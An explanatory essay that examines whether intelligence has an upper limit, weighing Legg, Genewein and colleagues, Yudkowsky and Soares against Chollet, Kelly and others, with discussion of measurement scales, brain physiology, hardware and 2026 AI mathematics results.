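# Whether intelligence has an upper limit, and what unbounded intelligence would mean for the economy and society

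## What it means for intelligence to have an upper limit

An upper limit on intelligence would be a level of mental performance that no mind or machine could exceed, however well designed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person and could therefore design even better machines. His definition sets no limit on this process. In 2026 the economist Noah Smith noted in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, yet daily life had changed little. He took seriously the possibility that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

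Opinions on the limit differ widely. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg asks whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible and answers "absolutely not." Others talk as if intelligence had no limit. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly counted that belief among five unsupported assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI, and suggested that people might already be at or near the maximum. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks clever people are fairly close to it.

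Forecasts for society depend on how far the limit is above human intelligence. If it is far above, machines may come to outdo whole research fields, and society may face repeated upheavals. If it is close, AI supplies a great deal of cheap, fast thinking of a familiar kind, which Smith compares to another industrial revolution.

### Capability, learning efficiency and power

People in this dispute use the word "intelligence" in several senses. One is *capability*, which is what a system can get done, given its skills, speed, memory, tools and number of copies. Another is *learning efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains per unit of experience and prior knowledge. Chollet reserves the word "intelligence" for learning efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes this view of intelligence as capability per unit of input, where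 the inputs may include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power.

Capability can easily rise without any gain in learning efficiency. An office that runs a thousand copies of a program gets far more done than one that runs a single copy, though no copy learns a new job any faster. So one can consistently believe that learning efficiency has little room left to rise and that capability has a lot. Smith comes close to this position in a Noahpinion essay, arguing that even if machines never surpass people by as much as people surpass dogs, productivity could still rise a lot, because anyone with the money can build more data centres and run more copies.

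*Power* is the ability to change the world, and it depends on resources and position as well as capability. An official of modest ability who approves a ministry's spending has far more power than a chess program that no grandmaster can beat. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), say that separating capability from power rebuts the notion that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. The distinction only partly supports that conclusion, because it shows that a very capable system need not be powerful but leaves open whether people would keep the resources and positions they now hold.

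One of two thresholds that come up often is *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Legg uses a slightly stricter version, which he calls minimal AGI, and he described a two-stage test for it on the Google DeepMind podcast. The system must first match typical human performance on every task in a large collection. Then a team with full access to the system's internals gets a month or two to look for an ordinary mental task at which it fails, and if they find one, the system is not AGI.

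*Artificial superintelligence*, or ASI, is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a rough benchmark of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The benchmark restricts the experts to 2010 technology because with unlimited access to new tools, they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine would ever count as superior to them. Legg, who also worked on the paper, admits that every definition of ASI he has tried has had significant problems.

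Genewein and colleagues relate the two thresholds using the *Legg-Hutter score*, which Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The score is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more. A task is computable if a program could in principle simulate the agent's surroundings and give out the rewards. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a rough guide. The score has a maximum, which an idealised agent called AIXI achieves by definition, but no computer could run AIXI.

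On that measure, then, intelligence has a *ceiling*, meaning a level that a stated measure of intelligence or capability cannot exceed. The distance between human performance and the ceiling on a task is the *headroom*, which can be enormous or very small.

### Four claims that sound alike

A person who calls machine intelligence unlimited may mean any of the following:

- No maximum exists: whatever level a system reaches, a higher one is possible.
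- The maximum lies far above human level.
- Nothing will stop growth in the period that matters, say the next few decades.
- The effects of intelligence on the world are unlimited.

Each of these claims can be true while the next one on the list is false. Suppose a machine reads medical scans for signs of cancer, and some scans don't contain the answer, so no reader can get more than 97% of scans right. If each new version of the machine halves the remaining gap, successive versions might score 95%, 96%, 96.5%, 96.75% and so on. There is no maximum, because a better version can always follow. But a doctor who scores 95% is already close to 97%, so the limit is not far above human level.

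If the doctor instead scores 60%, the limit is 37 points above human level, but the machine can still stop improving at 70%, well below the limit, if the hospitals run out of scans to train it on. Even if the scans keep coming and the machine improves every year for half a century, it cannot save more lives than there are people with the cancer. It will save fewer if surgeons are scarce or the treatment is poor.

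Once these claims are separated, some of the opponents disagree less than they seem to. Legg's "absolutely not" is about how far the limit is from human intelligence, and does not deny that a limit exists. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AIs, but they also insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Kelly, on the other side, argues that reason is probably finite because temperature, speed, space and time all are. Physicists do not know whether space is finite, but even if reason is, its limit could be a million times above us. Finiteness therefore does not settle Kelly's better question, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

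The claim about continued growth needs its own evidence, because progress can stall at many levels. Ord lists several. At the highest, even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game if its opponent started with a big enough advantage. Lower limits are set by the matter and energy in one solar system, the capabilities of silicon chips, the capabilities of neural networks, and gaps in the training data. Self-improvement might stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began it. Ord objects that writers on self-improving AI often assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient.

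As for effects on the world, Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thought holds back progress. In his example, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. He is right that being smarter is not the same as being better informed, but the example goes too far, since old data often contain more than anyone has yet extracted from them.

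### The choice of scale

Whether growth looks limitless also depends on what one counts. Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, which compare strength by results. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity: give each player a strength, and the ratio of two strengths is the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten. Leaving draws aside, a program's results against one fixed opponent would run like this:

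| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If a chess program gains 400 rating points every ten years, its rating rises linearly and its odds of winning rise exponentially, while its share of games won eventually almost stops rising. All three measures describe the same games. Ord remarks that a paper reporting that chess programs have improved "only" linearly could as well have reported exponential progress.

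Of the three measures, only the share of games won has an upper limit, which is 100%. If Elo points rise without limit, so do the odds, and vice versa.

The same thing happens with an engineering measure, the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. If a system gets a fraction *r* of its tasks right, it fails on average once every 1/(1 − *r*) tasks. At 99% that is one failure in 100 tasks, at 99.99% one in 10,000, and at 100% the interval is infinite. A graph of this measure could reach infinity on a particular date without anything impossible happening, because the system had stopped making mistakes at that kind of task. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists needed decades to establish that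 the infinity came from their coordinates and not from the black hole.

Some popular measures of AI progress can also rise without limit even though the performance they measure has a maximum. The research organisation METR reports a "time horizon", which is roughly how long a person would take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete. Ord notes that even an infinite horizon would indicate only perfect reliability at the sort of computer work in METR's tests. The system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack originality. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one capabilities index. The index has no maximum, although every benchmark in it has a top score of 1. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the index appears as exponential growth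 in the time horizon.

Whether intelligence is unbounded can depend on how it is measured. Some measures track what people need from a system better than others do, so the choice of measure isn't just a matter of taste. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, all of which must go right, with no chance to correct a mistake. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job about 4 times in 100,000. At 99.99% per step, the worker completes it about 90 times in 100, even though accuracy per step has risen by less than one percentage point. One person may therefore conclude from these numbers that accuracy is nearly at its ceiling, while another concludes that machines could become vastly more useful.

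### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Talk of a maximum assumes that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, which Kelly denies. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says that science has no evidence of any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

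In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that the possible goals and environments are numerous and that no principled way exists to weight them into one figure. One model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give it a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill with errors that hardly any person would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They also point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence requires a single ordering on its vertical axis. A single highest point requires one too. The Legg-Hutter score has a ceiling because it uses one set of weights, which favours simple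 tasks, and by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that set is one choice among many.

A good but incomplete reply is that weights matter only when each system is better at some tasks. If one system does better than another at every task, it has the higher weighted average whatever the weights, so ranking the two doesn't require a single scale. The definition of ASI relies on this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the race to superintelligence stopped, agree in If Anyone Builds It's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is not a simple quantity and that capabilities can plateau. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a simple quantity either, and humans are still far more capable than chimpanzees. A lead in one skill also doesn't count for much by itself, since a squirrel's memory for acorns, for example, gives it no control over what happens to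 the forest.

Kelly expects trade-offs to prevent any one machine from excelling at everything, as they do in the rest of engineering. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and artificial minds work differently. They may all be right about individual systems. But Kelly also grants that machines as a class outdo any individual person in speed, lifting and precise cutting, even though no single machine does all three. A factory owner can buy several machines. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues allow a collective of millions of instances to count as one ASI. The argument from trade-offs is much weaker against a collection of specialised systems that pass work to one another.

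The objection does rule out a single answer to how much room there is to improve on human performance. Chess, proof, persuasion and forecasting each have their own ceiling, if they have one, and their own room for improvement. Smith suspects that this room varies greatly between tasks. In Noahpinion, he expects AI to become better at mathematics than Terence Tao, often called the greatest living mathematician, but thinks it may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to get lunch.

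## The case that the limit lies far above human level

Kelly asked why people could not already be at the maximum of intelligence. Those who expect machines to go much further answer that bodies and living cells limit the human brain but not a building full of computers.

### What holds brains back

*The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), by the journalist Douglas Fox, gives reasons why evolution cannot simply produce a cleverer brain. The brain already needs a lot of energy. It makes up 2% of an adult's weight but burns 20% of the calories the body uses at rest, and 65% in a newborn. A baby's skull also has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright.

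Even if evolution got round both, a bigger brain would need longer axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, and signals would take more time to travel along them. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the brain's volume in species with larger brains, which leaves a smaller share for the parts of the cells that do the computing.

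Primate brains ease the problem with small, tightly packed nerve cells. A rodent brain with as many nerve cells as a human brain would weigh about 45 kilograms. But cells can shrink only so far before noise makes their signals unreliable. A nerve cell fires by opening ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane that heat alone can open by accident. Channels that were harder to open would be more reliable but would take more energy, so cells rely on having many easily opened ones, whose accidental openings average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide has too few channels for this, so a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

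So human intelligence may have stopped where it did because of the properties of nerve cells, even if far better minds are possible. That removes one reason for thinking that people are at the maximum, though it doesn't show that higher intelligence is possible. However, Fox also reports that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation, although their brains look very different. Convergence of this kind usually suggests that a design has little room left for improvement. But all these animals build their circuits from nerve cells, so the convergence may show only what is best for those cells, and engineers can use other materials.

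### Brain and data centre

Legg's main argument for superintelligence is a comparison of hardware. On the Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he set the brain beside a large data centre:

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
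| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

The data centre is ahead by a factor of a million to 100 million on every row. Legg expects machines to outdo people at reasoning just as cranes outdo them at lifting and the Hubble telescope at seeing.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about hardware. If physics limits thinking through any of these four quantities, the brain is far from the limit. But the ratios don't measure thought, and they shouldn't be multiplied together. Power and weight are totals, and a data centre can have more of both without using either efficiently. The essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain's energy use for signalling is within about a factor of ten of the physical minimum for its layout. On that estimate, the data centre's advantage in power comes from using far more energy, and there is little to gain from using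 it more efficiently.

The advantage in signal speed is also smaller than it looks. Light travels 10 million times as fast as a brain signal moving at 30 metres per second, but a data centre is much larger than a brain. The brain signal crosses 15 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, while a signal at the speed of light crosses a data centre 300 metres wide in one microsecond, which is still 5,000 times as quick.

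A more basic gap in the argument is that hardware needs the right program to be intelligent. A data centre could use all 200 megawatts on payroll calculations without being intelligent at all. Legg therefore ties his forecast to a growing understanding of how to build intelligent systems. He also leaves open whether some abilities require so much computation that even a superintelligence would not be much better at them than people.

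In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, published by If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares try to estimate thinking speed from hardware speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about 100 times a second. If doing the work of one firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, a machine running at a billion operations a second could do that work a million times a second, or 10,000 times as often as the neuron. At that rate, a mind would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

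They consider 1,000 operations a generous allowance. It covers only the information that a firing passes on, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. There is no agreed figure for that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed many more than 1,000 steps in a row. One reason to agree with them is that a neuron that fires 100 times a second fires at most 50 times in half a second, so anything a person can do in that time, such as recognising a friend, needs few steps in sequence. The brain makes up for its slowness by doing a great many things at once.

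However, a machine also has to do those things, and to fetch the data for them. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can take longer than the computing itself. The switches would therefore allow a factor of 10,000, but a whole system might achieve much less. Even a factor of 100 would fit a year of thought into less than four days.

### Six advantages that grow with computing power

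Apart from its speed, a digital mind differs from a brain in that it consists of code and data, which any sufficiently powerful computer can run, pause or copy. Genewein and colleagues derive six advantages from this, all of which grow as computers improve.

Three of these advantages concern a single system. It can take in and put out information faster, and today's language models already read several books in seconds. It can think faster, by running each step more quickly or following many lines of thought at once. It can also hold more in memory. A person can keep only a handful of unfamiliar items in mind and cannot buy more working memory, whereas the owner of an AI system can install more chips. Further increases in speed and memory may bring diminishing returns, but brains cannot be scaled up in these ways at all.

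The fourth advantage is that a system can move from one computer to another, which lets an existing system benefit from every later improvement in hardware. The fifth is that a system can be copied exactly. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but each additional copy of a trained system needs only another computer and starts with everything the original has learned.

The sixth is shared experience. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its internal settings. If 1,000 identical copies each work on different cases, their operator can average the adjustments and apply the result to all of them, so that each copy learns from the experience of the other 999. People have to put what they've learned into words, and much of it is lost. More computing power allows more copies, and so more experience to share. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a record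 of what someone else did can lack the causal information needed to learn how to make decisions.

Machines' ability to communicate quickly may also be a disadvantage. N. Lawrence argues that people have to form compact concepts and rich models of the world and of one another because they can communicate only slowly compared with how much they can process internally. A machine that can exchange everything in full may never need to form them. Training on human text seems to give machines many human concepts anyway, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

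How quickly the advantages grow depends on *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, it would grow 10-billion-fold in ten years. Spending cannot grow this fast forever, but even if it stopped growing, the cost of running a given system would still fall about fourfold a year, or a millionfold in a decade. The number of copies would rise more slowly if better systems each needed more computing power, as they well might.

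### The argument from collectives

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could become superintelligent as a group even if, despite these advantages, no single system ever reasons better than a competent person. Millions or billions of such systems, each running much faster than a person, could divide up a problem, specialise and share whatever any of them learned. Human organisations already do things that none of their members could do alone, though they have far fewer members and communicate much more slowly.

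Numbers on this scale are now plausible. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the data centres being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they produced a working operating system with its own drivers, windows and installer. This is evidence that AI can organise a long job, but not that it can outdo the best human organisations, since human teams have written many operating systems.

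Copies of one system are more likely than people to make the same mistakes, so they gain less from pooling their answers. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies each have the same 60% chance but all make the same mistakes, their vote will be right only 60% of the time. Copies with different training or information would fall somewhere in between. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical systems can gain from working together. Some problems are also hard to divide among copies because each step depends on the one before, so only working faster helps.

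Their co-author Alexander Lerchner has proposed a further obstacle, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as force. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover new concepts. On his view, a model trained on an equally large body of writing from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Genewein and colleagues reply that collectives might go far beyond human level even if the barrier held for each member. Their reply is convincing for work that existing concepts can handle, but less so for fundamental science, since a million systems that cannot form a new concept won't obviously form one together.

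### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the field where AI has most clearly gone beyond what human experts had achieved. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of an argument. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and AI had helped solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

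On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, trivial cases aside. An internal Claude model found a transformation that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the formal proof passed three separate proof checkers.

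Claude had human help with the Riemann proof. In an account included in the blogger thezvi's post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real one, where it "far outpaced" him. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands the result. His colleague Jonathan Keating had found many familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, but at first glance he thought this one was completely different. If that impression is right, it counts against Lerchner's barrier, at least in mathematics.

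People might have got there eventually. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though it is unfinished and, by his own account, has problems. The year's results therefore show that the pace of human mathematicians was not a ceiling, but not how far away the ceiling is.

### Work that is hard to check

Proofs are unusually easy to check. A system can attempt a proof thousands of times and get a clear right-or-wrong result to learn from each time, which few jobs offer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models can solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

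Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work support this worry. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand for the November round against the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

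So a system's lead over people in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it will do where no checker exists. But these results are not evidence that people are near a ceiling at such work. The employees did better than the models, so the models' limit is below human level, and it is more likely to come from their training than from a ceiling on the work itself.

The scores are also rising. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average of 65% in its October round. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. Scores on freelance work have risen too, from a much lower start. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a reasonable client's satisfaction.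 Eight months later the figure was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Some of that gain may come from a better set-up, which included over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts.

Others read the trend less favourably. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is far messier than benchmarks, and that AI's progress at it is falling further behind the forecasts. Progress also may not continue smoothly past human level. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested. For much other work the only test is human judgment, and people may be unable to tell a very good plan from a brilliant one. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem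 and count it among the things that could stall AI. Even if the limit lies far above human level, this problem could keep machines from ever reaching it.

### Equipment or intelligence

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that machines are merely better equipped. A clerk with a faster calculator and a bigger filing cabinet gets more done but is no more intelligent, and the same might be true of an AI with more speed, memory and copies.

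The objection fails if the question is about capability, which by definition includes speed, memory and copies. Differences in equipment can also determine what is possible at all. No person could finish a line of reasoning that would take them 10,000 years, but a mind 10,000 times faster could finish it in a year. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the Spanish conquistadors, who gained a dominant position over people with the same kind of brain. Disease and local allies account for much of that success, which weakens the example, but it still illustrates that large differences in what groups can achieve need not come from differences between their brains.

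The objection is stronger when applied to learning efficiency, which extra speed and copies don't improve. But recent progress hasn't come from extra equipment alone. Genewein and colleagues point out that just giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess. The breakthroughs came from programs that could select which possibilities to ignore, and knowing where to look is a large part of what people ordinarily call intelligence.

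Some direct evidence on learning also comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments and counts how many actions it needs to solve them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The software company MindStudio notes that the model could keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while older models were tested under less favourable conditions. It also notes that the ARC Prize team does not regard a top score as proof of general intelligence. The count of actions also leaves out what the model learned beforehand. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge into account, and a system trained on a large part of the internet brings far more of it to a new game than any person does. In theory, learning from data has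 a maximum, which AIXI attains, but a model's beating people at these games doesn't show how far below that maximum people are.

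## The case that human reasoning is already close to the limit

In March 2026 Chollet posted a short argument that intelligence may have much less room to grow than people suppose. He thinks it is a conversion ratio with a best possible value, whereas many people picture it as a quantity like height, so that a future machine might have an IQ of 10,000. In a passage quoted in Smith's essay on Noahpinion, he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, more work changes very little. Chollet grants that clever individuals are not quite at the optimum and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he expects people to get most of those advantages too by using tools.

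### Intelligence as a ratio

The definition behind this argument comes from Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging a system by its skill at a task, because a programmer can buy skill by building in the solution or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. His measure therefore divides by both. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over some range of tasks, of

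(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far a task differs from what the system practised on. Prior knowledge and experience count only to the extent that they are relevant to the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an unfamiliar card game. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 30 units of experience and the second needs 70. The first uses 40 units in total and the second uses 80, so the first scores twice as high.

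Such a ratio might have a best value, as it does in a game with eight equally likely hidden rules where each move answers one yes-or-no question. Two moves can distinguish at most four rules, so no player, however clever, can be sure of finding the right one in fewer than three moves. A player who needs four moves is already at 75% of the optimum.

Averaging over tasks also requires weighting them, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single scales applies here too. Someone who weights the tasks differently will get a different optimum, and perhaps a different answer about how close people are to it.

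### Why a limited ratio doesn't limit capability

Capability is roughly learning efficiency multiplied by resources, so it can keep growing after efficiency reaches its limit. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a system that learns exactly as efficiently as a person and works 50 times as fast. In one year the copies do 50 million person-years of work. If people learn at 80% of the optimal efficiency, replacing the copies with perfect learners would raise this to 62.5 million, while building a second data centre of the same size would raise it to 100 million.

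The multiplication is only approximate, because copies tend to share mistakes and some work has to happen in sequence. A project that would take one person 200 years would still take four years if every step depended on the one before, however many copies were available. The multiplication fails altogether when evidence is scarce. If a volcano has erupted three times since records began, a million copies have the same three eruptions to study as one volcanologist. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, says that reasoning in general fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts." In such cases learning efficiency does set the limit, and Chollet's claim about people matters a great deal.

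His remark about tools is less convincing. A database gives its user perfect recall and a calculator gives fast arithmetic, but before AI, no tool sped up reasoning. Anyone who wants to reason 50 times as fast has to let a machine do the reasoning.

Besides efficiency in using experience, Chollet's paper mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that intelligence per computing step must have a limit. His argument, in the Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*, starts from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man in a room carries out a computer program by hand. Storrs Hall supposes that the program is an AI that keeps rewriting itself to do the same thinking in fewer steps, while the man works no faster. If the savings had no limit, the man would eventually produce superhuman thought in real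 time by shuffling cards, which Storrs Hall considers clearly impossible.

He is surely right that a limit exists, since every thought takes at least one step, but it could be very high. Storrs Hall puts the man's disadvantage at about a quadrillion to one. Even if programs became a billion times as efficient as today's, the man would still need more than 11 days for each second of thought.

### The exchange of 2017

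Chollet had argued against runaway machine intelligence before, on different grounds. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued mainly that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and culture. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus might not survive for more than a few days, that children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn language when they return, and that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world. He concluded that people's environment limits their intelligence more than their brains do.

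Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. On exceptional people, he argues convincingly that the differences between humans cover only a tiny part of what might be possible, since Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. Similarly, the fact that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that people can't.

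He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and became far better than any human player. That is good evidence that people were far below the limit at Go. But a Go program can play against itself millions of times, and few other activities provide experience so easily. Chollet's point about surroundings still applies where experience comes slowly.

The two men also disagreed about the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Chollet took this to mean that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that the average gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern, whereas the actual world is full of patterns. One of his examples is a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule known as Laplace's gives the probability of heads on the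 next flip as

(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, 200 flips will produce about 146 heads, and Laplace's rule will give an estimate of 147 ÷ 202, or about 73%. The rule would also learn the bias of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails and so on, the rule settles on a probability of one in three, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts nearly every flip. People are more general learners than Laplace's rule, and the theorem leaves open whether something else could be more general than people.

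### How close people are to the optimum

How close human reasoning is to the limit may depend on the kind of problem, as it does for Laplace's rule. After 200 flips of an ordinary biased coin, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads is usually within about three percentage points of the true value, and no mind could do much better without other information about the coin. On a repeating sequence, the same rule performs far below the optimum.

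A month after Chollet's posts, the blogger Alex Towell made a similar objection in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Towell accepts that people learn from few examples almost as well as possible, but only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced, which could be broken down into a few parts. Part of Towell's argument rests on the no free lunch theorem, which supports it no better than it supported Chollet's argument in 2017.

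Towell's better argument concerns working memory. People can hold about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 more, but the person using it still has to compare them a few at a time and may never notice a pattern that involves all 500. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts affect one another. People worked on the problem for decades before the AI system AlphaFold solved it.

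This argument overstates the handicap of a small working memory. A person with a pencil can work out whether a random row of 500 ones and zeros has an even number of ones by going along the row and keeping track of odd and even, although no seven of the digits, or even 499, give any clue to the answer. A larger working memory may well help with discovering such a rule, which is much harder than applying it. AlphaFold is also poor evidence about learning efficiency, because it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. Its success shows what memory and data can do, and Chollet never denied that machines would have more of both.

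In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. His later claim that people are near such a limit is a conjecture, though it fitted the test results when he made it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that people had solved all 135 of the test's games, while every leading AI model had scored below 1%.

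Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had overtaken the typical player on nearly every level. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, it used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the typical player, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* treats the number of actions as a measure of how efficiently a player converts information, which is close to Chollet's ratio. By that measure, the typical person reaches at most about half of the optimal efficiency on these games.

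That is probably too harsh. The count leaves out what the model knew beforehand and how much it reasons between moves. The comparison is also with the median player, while Chollet's claim was about smart people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation previously used the second-best player as its baseline. Memory also accounts for part of the result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 99.9% with the adapter, but only 62.7% when the model could carry forward nothing except its own notes. The results are weak evidence against the view that typical people are near the optimum, and they leave open how close the best people are.

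### What people are able to understand

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that any mind could. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks brains are general in the same way, so a cleverer being would differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by building computers. He considers the claim that some things make sense only to another kind of mind an appeal to the supernatural. He also holds that knowledge has no end, because each solution brings new and better problems, so he doesn't think people are anywhere near knowing everything.

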